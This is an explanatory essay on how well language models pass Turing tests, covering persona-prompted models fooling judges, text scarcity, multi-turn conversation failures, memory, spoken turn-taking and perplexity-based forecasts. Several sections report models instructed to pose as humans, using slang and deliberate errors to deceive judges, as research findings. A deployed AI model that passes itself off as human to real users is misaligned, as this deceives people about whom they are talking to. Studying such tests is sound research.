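Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain why other models passed. Their judges took an average of 14 minutes to identify the machine and 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. But their results don't show that extra time helped. The judges who decided within five minutes were all correct, and the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right. However, judges made only one mistake in the games with the machine, so any effect of game length would have been hard to detect there.

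Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly in a later experiment, recruiting 205 people from Prolific for 396 games that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, Llama in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. The extra time may have helped judges a little, since Llama had scored 65 percent and ELIZA 27 percent with Prolific users in the five-minute games, but each decline is small enough to be due to chance.

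| Test | Model | Persona | Time | Judges chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | local student, formal language | no limit, 14 minutes on average | 1 of 37 games |
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B | introverted young person, slang | up to 5 minutes | 73%, 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, third study | GPT-5, Llama 3.1 405B | the same | 15 minutes | 59%, 56% |
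| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | young Finn, written by the model | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 16 of 36 games, 3 undecided |

The model and its prompt explain the disagreement better than the time limit does. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and GPT-4o, which is somewhat newer than GPT-4-Turbo, also failed Jones and Bergen's test when it had no persona. But if GPT-4-Turbo had deceived judges as often as GPT-4o did, it would have won about eight of its 37 games, so its age can't be the whole explanation.

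Temtsin and colleagues instructed the model to make frequent grammatical errors but also to use formal language, which is a strange way for a student to chat. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself, so the replies may have come suspiciously fast unless the chat software added a delay. The judges, who played one game in a quiet laboratory, may also have concentrated harder than people who each played eight rounds online. Testing GPT-4-Turbo with the slang persona in the same laboratory could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the setting.

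### Harder judges

The Finnish test may only partly answer the complaint about time. Its games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant was judge and witness at once, and judges asked only about five questions on average. Of the 33 judges who reached a decision, 17 were right. With so few verdicts, the true accuracy of such judges could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 67 percent.

Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the machine would fail, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a person in 23 assessments, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one game, a judge took the machine for the person because it had left out a comma and used a spoken form roughly like "gonna". The judges evidently knew colloquial Finnish well, but underestimated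 how well a machine could write it. They did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models.

People who share an unusual activity may be harder to deceive. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. If climbers seldom write about such things, this may be a gap in world knowledge that more text would not easily fill.

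Friends also know things about each other that no public text contains. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the system and the real researcher for up to ten minutes and correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 games. When the system competed with a friend of the researcher at posing as the researcher, judges preferred the system in 7 of 10 games. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The rules limited conversation to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and banned questions such as what the judge had given the researcher for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues cite other research in which imitations failed with acquaintances but did much better with strangers.

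Machines are easier to detect when they speak than when they write. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly identified 84 percent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine, but they also misidentified 30 percent of dialogues between two people. Text leaves out hesitations, tone of voice and the timing of turns, which human speakers manage without effort.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which experts questioned one of the leading models of 2026 for an hour or more. Jones and Bergen leave to future work tests with expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts, practice with feedback and conversations of several hours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor chose two-hour interviews for their bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test. The existing results support the narrower claim that language models with a suitable persona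 can pass for people in short written chats with non-expert strangers.

### Passing as human and conversing well

A machine can converse well and still fail a Turing test. If a judge asks about tax law, Finnish grammar and the chemistry of bread, a partner who explains all three clearly is probably a machine. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the machine nearly two thirds of the time when it had no persona, though it presumably knew as much and reasoned as well as it did with one. To pass, a model may have to converse worse in some respects, by forgetting details or avoiding a question. ChatGPT 5.2's prompt allowed it to do both.

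Passing is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because judges compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines write, which may be out of date. This helps explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than actual people. Unlike GPT-4.5, the human witnesses had no instructions to play an introvert who uses slang, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well as the machine with those instructions.

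Jones and Bergen nevertheless deny that their models won through such tricks alone, because a machine has to seem more human than its human competitor in half of the games. A missing comma can decide a verdict when both partners have already given sensible answers, as it did in the Finnish test, but it would not make a program that replied as mechanically as ELIZA seem human. The machines had to understand unexpected remarks and stay in character, which no program could do reliably in the days of the Loebner Prize.

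But eight messages give a judge little chance to notice the faults that matter between people who talk regularly. LaMDA contradicted itself about Yuri Gagarin only after several turns. Friends also expect each other to remember last week's conversation, which a judge can't test by talking to a stranger for five or fifteen minutes.

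## Which resource is scarce now?

Current systems still lack many rare facts, do badly when a user gives a request in pieces, remember little about the person they are talking to, and mistime their spoken replies. Only some of these faults come from a shortage of computing power or knowledge.

### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put online and when developers will have used it all for training. They took Google's index as a measure of the searchable web:

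250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each of these numbers, Epoch AI estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It thought only 10 to 40 percent of this text was good enough for training, but that developers could usefully train on the good part several times. After both adjustments, it put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

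The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that these sets would match the size of the stock in 2028, with an 80 percent chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would reach that point sooner. The forecast still looks reasonable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the stock, and at 2.4-fold growth a year, training sets would match the stock in two and a half years.

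However, the forecast's earlier 2022 version had high-quality text running out by 2024. Researchers then found that models can learn as much from carefully filtered web pages as from books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text repeatedly does little harm. Epoch AI says the first finding increased its estimate of good text fivefold, and the second multiplied it by another two to five. The size of the stock therefore depends on what developers know how to use.

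The supply of text is also uneven across languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content. If that share holds for tokens, the searchable web has about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering, a fifth of the number DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on across all languages.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps and closed platforms such as Facebook each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. But private messages are probably the most relevant text for a conversational machine, because in them people talk to somebody they know.

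Under the corrected scaling law for prediction error, going from 33 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the error by only about 0.013 nats, a tenth of the error that limited text added to GPT-3. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the law. Average error is also a poor measure of rare knowledge, because it barely changes if a model fails to learn a fact that appears once in a billion tokens.

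### Spending computation instead of text

Each year, text on the web grows by about 3 percent, while the computation developers use for training grows fourfold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, therefore asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. In their main experiments they used 200 million tokens, somewhat more language than a 13-year-old has encountered.

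The obvious way to use more computation is to train on the same text again. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), earlier research found that about four passes work nearly as well as fresh text, that further passes help noticeably up to about 16, and that the gains end at about 40. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes, the model began to memorise its training text and its error on other text rose. Making the model larger eventually had the same effect, and with the usual settings a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

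Two changes helped. The first was much stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. The second was training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random numbers and picks up somewhat different patterns.

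| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest error (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, repeated passes | 3.75 | 43 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 31 |
| The same, averaging unlimited models | 3.17 | 24 |

With the usual settings, a model would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the error in the last row. The last two rows are extrapolations, because nobody can train infinitely many models of infinite size. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained was five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and a model with the usual settings would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

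Making up for a shortage of text takes a lot of computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the researchers' settings suggest, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the computation needed to train a model of 10 million parameters, the size that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives for 200 million tokens. Using the result can take less computation, though. A single new model of 300 million parameters, trained on the original text and on text generated by eight models of the same size, kept 83 percent of the improvement.

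The method also worked on a specialised subject, mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models combined scored an average of 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained with ordinary settings on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. About half of the gain over ordinary training on the same 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated passes over the text, and the rest came from combining the models.

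Another use of computation is to have a model rewrite the text. For example, the statement that the American military developed the Delphi method of forecasting in the 1950s can become a question and an answer. This adds no facts, but models learn a fact better when it appears many times, and a new wording is harder to memorise by rote than an exact copy. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the recommended amount of text. Rewriting that text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating it. But they built their rewriting program from a model already trained on far more text. Some of that model's knowledge may have leaked into the results, even though they rewarded the program for staying faithful to the source.

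Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran a cleaner test, in which the rewriting model had learned only from the same 5 billion tokens it rewrote and was no larger than the model being trained. A model of 3 billion parameters got worse after three passes through the original text. With rewritten text mixed in, it did better than the best model trained on the original alone, and the same was true of every smaller size they tried.

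Computation can therefore replace some text, at least in small models. Kim and colleagues expect their gain to persist at larger scales, but the largest collection they tested had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from. Even if a fivefold gain carries over, training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year would outgrow it in less than two years. Rewriting text also can't add facts that nobody wrote down. For general knowledge, text is now becoming scarcer than computing power. Better methods of learning from text would help most, and children show that such methods are possible, at least for language.

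### A request in pieces

People rarely say everything they want in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model gets a task piece by piece. One of their problems asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour, for a net gain of 12, so the answer is five hours.

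In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is preparing to fight his sister, makes 20 snowballs an hour, and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned may say three hours and then have to abandon that answer. A second language model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and fitting its wording to the conversation.

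Laban and colleagues split 600 tasks in this way and ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. As a check, they also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the best models they tested:

| Task | Original request | List in one message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
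| Commands to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues summarise the fall in scores as one from 90 to 65 percent, but their detailed results look worse. Models lost 39 percent of their scores on average when requests were split across several messages. When they received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95 percent of their original scores, so splitting the requests had removed little information. Splitting a request across two messages was enough to lower scores.

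The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found that the best results fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between the best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early, and then stick to it when later messages contradicted it.

More knowledge would not help here, because by the end, the conversation contained everything the model needed. More computation while answering did not help either. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which generate reasoning before they reply, lost about as much as the other models. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

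On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 percent with the original requests and 59 percent when they were split across messages. Repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised the lower score to 65 percent, and listing them all again at the end raised it to 77 percent. GPT-4o scored 91 percent when it received the same list without the preceding conversation, so its own earlier replies had apparently lowered its score.

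In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants. A method they based on this idea considerably reduced the losses in several models. This explanation also attributes the problem to how models handle conversation, and it is compatible with much of what Laban and colleagues observed. Someone who was asked when Jay will be ready would probably ask what he still has to do.

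All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have since proposed several remedies, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites some of them, including training that rewards a model for holding back an answer and a method that resets the conversation when the model becomes uncertain. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains. The results also call for caution because the users were simulated, although Laban and colleagues think that real users, who wander off the subject, would cause larger losses.

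### Remembering a particular person

A model can learn world knowledge, such as the fact that people worry before an operation, from public text. But no public text contains the fact that a user's sister had an operation last Tuesday, so developers can't supply this knowledge of a particular person by training the model on more of the web. The system has to learn it from the user, remember it, and bring it up at the right moment.

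Someone who talks to a machine for half an hour every day, at a combined 150 words a minute, produces about 1.6 million words of conversation in a year. That is about 2.2 million tokens, or 9 megabytes, which is easy to store. Rereading all of it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 4,000 times as much as writing a 500-token reply. A system can reuse some of this work between replies, but systems usually retrieve parts of the old conversations instead.

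*LongMemEval* (2024) introduced a widely used test of such memory. Its makers hide facts in a long series of conversations between a user and an assistant, and then ask about them in a later one. They test whether a system can:

- find a fact the user mentioned;
- combine facts from several conversations;
- work out when things happened;
- replace old facts with new ones, for example after the user moves house;
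- admit that the user never mentioned something.

The commercial assistants of 2024 did much worse on this test than when they had less to remember. Three changes of method improved the results: dividing conversations into smaller parts, adding extracted facts to the index, and using dates in the search. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems now range from 68 to 85 percent of questions answered correctly, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test.

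*Beyond Recall* also objects that every correct answer in LongMemEval is something the user literally said. The test doesn't show whether a system understands how that person thinks, and a system with a top score may do very badly on the paper's own test of this. That test may favour the different approach to memory that the paper promotes, but the objection is sound, because understanding someone includes being able to guess what they haven't said, as friends often can about a new film.

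LongMemEval's questions, like the quiz questions in most retrieval experiments, indicate what the system should look for. But a user might say only that they are visiting their sister, without repeating what they said about her operation in an earlier conversation. It isn't clear whether better search would be enough in such cases, or whether the model would have to use more computation to go through much more of the past before each reply.

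### Replying in time

A delay of a few seconds matters in speech, though it hardly does in writing. In 2009, Stivers and colleagues measured how long people take to answer yes-or-no questions in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the gap they found averaged 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found an average of 59 milliseconds.

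People can't think of a reply in the short gap between speakers. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that people take at least 200 milliseconds or so to react even to a signal they expect, at least 600 to find and prepare a single word, and well over a second to prepare a whole sentence. So they must start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. The gap varies from place to place. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer among speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of Australia, though the figure comes from only 62 pairs.

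Simple voice assistants wait for silence, turn the speech into text, have a language model write a reply and then read it aloud. The silence has to be long enough to show that the speaker has finished and is not just pausing. Newer *full-duplex* systems listen while they speak. In *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Models* (2024), the model reads the user's words as they arrive and produces signals to start speaking, continue or go back to listening. If the user interrupts, the model has to determine whether to stop speaking.

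When a listener speaks, whether the speaker should carry on can depend on what the listener means. "Mm-hm" usually means that the speaker should continue, but "no, the other one" means that they should stop. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) suggests that a system can handle pauses mainly by detecting silence but must understand language to handle interruptions. A common test, Full-Duplex-Bench, covers both, as well as the ends of turns and short responses such as "mm-hm". *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a newer version that adds background speech and other people talking to the user.

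*HiThink Turn* (2026) reports that its system took an average of 625 milliseconds to reply, three times the human average in Stivers and colleagues' ten languages. Deciding whose turn it was took 160 of those milliseconds. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 ways of detecting turns. The best one recognised 84.5 percent of the ends of turns, with a typical delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5 percent of interruptions, with a delay of 994 milliseconds. A machine with that detector would talk over an interrupting user for about a second. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so a detector can raise them by reacting to more pauses, including ones that don't end a turn.

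Some delays come from the rule a system uses to decide when to respond. At first, HiThink Turn responded to an interruption only when it judged that a reply was due. When its designers also let it respond as soon as it recognised an interruption, successful responses rose from 89 to 98 percent and the average time to decide fell from 3.4 seconds to 1.3, with no change in the model's predictions.

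But speed can also be the limit. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could produce at most about 200 tokens in 200 milliseconds. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers would leave a long silence. It could reason while the user is talking, as people do, but a turn lasts only about two seconds on average, and the last words may change the right answer. Designers can use a smaller model to reply faster, but it will contain less knowledge. Faster hardware would reduce this conflict between replying quickly and answering well.

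A system can reply quickly and still reply badly. *EchoChain* (2026) points out that earlier tests of interruptions mostly measured timing and did not check whether a system's next words took account of what the user had said. If a user interrupts to correct a date, a system may stop talking at once but then continue with the old date. This resembles the failures that Laban and colleagues found in written conversations, and a faster computer would probably not prevent it.

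The table gives the most likely limit for each weakness:

| Weakness | Main evidence | Limiting resource |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Computation grows much faster than text; in small models it can replace some text (Kim and colleagues) | Text and methods of learning from it (uncertain for the largest models) |
| Requests in pieces | 39% average loss with all the information present; thinking did not help (Laban and colleagues) | Method (size of the problem uncertain for 2026 models) |
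| Memory of a person | 68–85% on questions about facts the user stated (*Beyond Recall*) | Knowledge only the user can supply, and methods of finding it (role of computation uncertain) |
| Slow spoken replies | 625 milliseconds, against about 200 for people (*HiThink Turn*) | Computing speed and method (shares uncertain) |
| Interruptions | About a second to detect one (*TurnBench*) | Mainly method (uncertain) |

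## Can one tell in advance how close a machine is?

Someone who knows which resource a machine lacks still doesn't know how far the machine is from conversing like a person. For most of their history, Turing tests were little help with this, because every program failed and the failures looked much the same whether success was two years away or fifty. A useful measure has to give scores long before a machine succeeds, and the scores should improve as conversation improves. Researchers also need to know which score would count as human.

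Both sides of the old dispute forecast progress from a quantity they could count early, but neither quantity tracks how well a machine converses. Lenat counted entries in Cyc and expected the program to start learning mostly by itself around 1994. Moravec counted operations per second and forecast when home computers would match a brain. Cyc grew from half a million entries to tens of millions without learning to converse. GPT-4.5 did nearly the same computation per token with or without a persona, but judges chose it as the human twice as often when it had one.

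Prediction error is a better candidate for measuring how close a machine is. Developers measure it throughout training, and predicting what people will write next requires a good deal of knowledge about them. But the comparison also requires a figure for human prediction error, and it is unclear what that figure is.

### Guessing the next letter

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict English text. He wanted to estimate the *entropy* of English, the average amount of information in each letter. This equals the average number of binary digits needed per letter when text is encoded as efficiently as possible.

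The computer scientist Matt Mahoney describes one of the experiments. A subject saw 100 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and kept guessing the next character until the guess was right. The subject chose from 27 characters, the letters and the space, and could consult a dictionary and tables of common letter combinations.

To see why this measures information, imagine that the subject has a twin who guesses in exactly the same order. Shannon could send the twin only the number of guesses each letter took, and the twin could reconstruct the text. The numbers therefore contain everything the letters do, but most of them are ones, so they take up few bits. If p₁ is the share of letters that took one guess, p₂ the share that took two, and so on, the entropy in bits per character lies between these limits:

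- upper limit: the sum of −pᵣ × log₂(pᵣ) over all r
- lower limit: the sum of r × (pᵣ − pᵣ₊₁) × log₂(r) over all r

If a subject needs one guess for 80 percent of letters, two for 10 percent, three for 5 percent and four for 5 percent, the entropy is between 0.5 and 1.02 bits per character. Shannon's results gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

Yuxi Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that the lower limit holds only if the subject guesses in the best possible order, which nobody can guarantee. Cover and King (1978) replaced the guesses with bets in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*. Their subjects divided their money among the 27 characters at odds of 27 for 1, so better predictions made the money grow faster. According to Liu, this produced an upper limit of 1.3 bits, the same as Shannon's.

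Programs reached this range early. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* mentions a statistical model from 1996 with an error of 1.22 bits per character. At that time, programs entered for the Loebner Prize failed after a few careful questions. The paper concludes that the uncertainty lies in the human benchmark rather than in the models.

### People against models

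A 2020 presentation listed a perplexity of about 12 per word for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which suggested that GPT-3 was still far from human performance. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to researchers who had extended a curve far beyond the models they had tested. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the figure and ran two experiments of their own.

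In the first experiment, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages of web text and saw the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 percent of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not seem to help, since the seven people who kept going for about five hours scored between 26 and 32 percent.

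Perplexity takes into account how sure a guesser is, which is lost when people guess only the most likely token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in the second experiment 54 people saw two candidates, the real next token and one from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Participants said how likely each candidate was to be the real one. From these answers, Shlegeris and colleagues worked out people's perplexity and found that it was higher than the small GPT-2 model's.

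The size of this gap is uncertain. Participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to understand, and tokens are unfamiliar units for people. In the guessing game, the gap shrank considerably, but did not disappear, when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. A model as small as GPT-2 could not hold a sensible conversation for long. Models therefore overtook people at prediction before they could converse like them, so matching human prediction is the wrong test of whether a machine can do so.

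Shlegeris and colleagues explain why skill at conversation differs from skill at predicting text. A person needs to find only one sensible reply to converse, while a model that predicts well has to assign the right probabilities to everything that might come next, including rare names and punctuation habits that have nothing to do with making sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' larger store of general knowledge may explain part of their lead, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

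A person in conversation does not have to predict what people write, because whatever the person writes is human text. The benchmark for a machine meant to pass as human should therefore be the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable it is, rather than how well people can predict it. This entropy corresponds to the constant E in the scaling law. No model's error can fall below E, but it might get close enough that nobody notices the difference.

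### Meena's scores

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports direct evidence that better prediction brings better conversation. It describes Meena, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters that learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

Paid raters judged how many replies were sensible and how many were also specific, the measures Google later used for LaMDA. The score is the average of the two percentages. As a reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, whereas a remark about Roger Federer would be both. For most of the systems, raters chatted about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and knew that they were talking to a program. Volunteers at Google held the conversations between people.

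| Speaker | Average of sensible and specific replies (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 86 |
| Meena, full version | 79 |
| Meena, basic version | 72 |
| Mitsuku | 56 |
| Cleverbot | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 48 |
| XiaoIce | 31 |

People scored below 100 mainly because they were often vague. They made sense 97 percent of the time but were specific only 75 percent. The comparison puts some of the other programs at a disadvantage. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize five times, but the version tested was the one on its website, not the one that had competed. XiaoIce's makers had designed it to keep users coming back, and testers shared an account, which interfered with its memory of whom it was talking to.

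Adiwardana and colleagues also trained many versions of Meena with different sizes, designs and amounts of training. Versions with lower perplexity scored higher, and perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.93). On a fixed set of short conversations, the figure was 94 percent. Perplexity could therefore serve as an indicator of the score, and a computer could calculate it without raters. The engineers suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to reach the human score of 86, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

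### Where the correlation breaks down

Meena's score rose from 72 to 79 without any change in the model's perplexity, which shows a weakness in using perplexity to predict the score. The basic version had begun to repeat itself in about a third of conversations, and it told one user again and again that it would love to go to Japan. A simple rule that threw out repetitive replies raised the score by 5 points, and a different way of choosing among likely words added the other 2. Together these changes closed half the gap between Meena and people.

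Google trained all the versions of Meena on the same conversations and compared their perplexity on the same test text, divided into the same tokens. Training data, test text and tokens differ between families of models. A model that divides text into longer tokens will have a higher perplexity per token even if it predicts the text equally well, and a model trained on encyclopedias may predict encyclopedias better but chat worse.

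Later training further weakens the connection between prediction error and conversational quality. Developers who train a model on people's preferences no longer want it to predict the average writer, who may be rude or mistaken, so it can get worse at predicting ordinary text while getting better at conversation. LaMDA's replies became much more sensible and specific after training on ratings.

LaMDA also partly tests the trend in another family of models. Specificity did not improve when Google went from 2 to 8 billion parameters, although a model four times larger normally predicts text better. After further training and with lookup, LaMDA's average score was 86 percent, the same as that of the people in the Meena study. The raters and conversations were different, so the matching scores do not prove that LaMDA did as well as people. LaMDA could also still contradict itself within a few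 messages, so a model can match the human score on these two questions without conversing as well as a person.

### How fast an ideal judge gathers evidence

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch, connected prediction error to the Turing test through a method they call the Direct Approach. It begins with an imaginary judge who knows exactly how likely a person and a machine are to write any given token.

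The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. Suppose people would write the first token 3 percent of the time and the machine 1 percent. The odds are now three to one that the writer is a person. If people would write the next token 10 percent of the time and the machine 20 percent, the odds halve to 1.5 to one. A third token that people would write 12 percent of the time and the machine 2 percent raises the odds sixfold, to nine to one.

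It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. When the text comes from a person, each token adds the following amount on average:

evidence per token = L − E

L is the model's prediction error on human text and E is the entropy of that text, both in nats. The difference is the extra surprise that the model suffers because its probabilities are not quite the human ones, and the same extra surprise gives the judge evidence against it. The judge therefore needs roughly this many tokens to reach given odds:

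tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) ÷ (L − E)

An ideal judge is 90 percent confident when the odds reach nine to one, so the number of tokens it needs is ln(9), about 2.2, divided by the gap between L and E in nats. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the gap for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is 0.23 nats, and the judge would need about 10 tokens to tell its writing from a person's. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the gap is 0.16 nats and the judge would need about 14 tokens, or roughly ten words. To keep the judge from reaching that confidence for 300 tokens, less than a page, a model would need a gap of only 0.007 nats.

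This formula describes a judge reading a person's text. A judge in a Turing test also reads the machine's text, where evidence may build up at a different rate. A model might write just as people do, except that one token in a hundred is a blunder that people would make once in a million tokens. Its error on human text would be only 0.01 nats above the minimum, so an ideal judge would have to read a person for about 220 tokens to reach nine-to-one odds. The judge would usually identify the machine sooner, after about 90 tokens on average, because a single blunder would be enough. Barnett and Besiroglu give separate formulas for the two cases, and Liu treats them as roughly equal once the machine is close to human. Prediction error alone can't establish that a model is that close, since developers normally measure it only on human text.

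### From error to computation

The scaling law gives the training computation needed to reach any given gap. With the corrected constants, a gap of 0.007 nats takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than a million times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run. It also takes about 5,700 trillion tokens of text, 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock on the web. Under the same law, a model needs about 50 times more computation to last twice as long against an ideal judge.

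These figures depend heavily on the constants. With the original constants, the computation needed for 300 tokens is about 140 times as large. The two fits also disagree about E by 0.13 nats, which is almost as large as Chinchilla's whole gap and about 18 times the largest gap that would let a model last for 300 tokens. Developers close to that threshold therefore could not tell from a model's error whether it had reached it. E may also not equal the entropy of human text, because it may partly reflect the limits of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

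Barnett and Besiroglu offer the result only as an upper bound on the computation a machine needs. They assume that a machine nobody can tell from a competent person must be competent too, but a competent machine need not resemble a person. A program can play excellent Go, for example, in a style no human would use. Nuño Sempere (2023), who reviewed the method for Epoch, also describes indistinguishability as a sufficient but not necessary sign of human-level ability. In a post about the work, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett adds that he does not expect developers to build such systems by copying human behaviour exactly.

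Real judges are also far weaker than the ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu model this with a *slowdown factor*. A judge with a slowdown of 10 gets only a tenth of the available evidence from each token and needs ten times as many tokens. They had no measurements, so they asked colleagues at Epoch, whose combined estimate ran from about 10 to 290 for the middle 70 percent of the probability. Liu quotes a median of 53. The corrected scaling law gives these requirements for lasting 300 tokens:

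| Slowdown of the judge | Largest gap allowed (nats) | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal) | 0.007 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 10 | 0.07 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 53 | 0.39 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 290 | 2.1 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The last figure is hard to believe. It is less than the computation needed to train GPT-BERT, the small model that did well on grammar in the BabyLM contest, and nobody would mistake several paragraphs from such a model for a person's. Even without that row, the estimates differ by a factor of several billion because they depend on a number that nobody has measured well.

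### How weak are real judges?

Liu estimated the slowdown from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then said whether their partner was a person. By Liu's count, each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens, and players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time. That accuracy, converted into odds, amounts to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu calculated that an ideal judge would have got 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so the players were 5 to 14 times slower. The estimate is uncertain because the game used several models, OpenAI has not published the computation behind GPT-4, and GPT-4's later training had changed how it writes.

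One can make a similar estimate without a scaling law by having people and programs judge the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's first two experiments. The original judges had been right in 54.6 percent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects machine-written text from the probabilities of its words, was right 89.4 percent of the time, although it could not ask questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9 percent.

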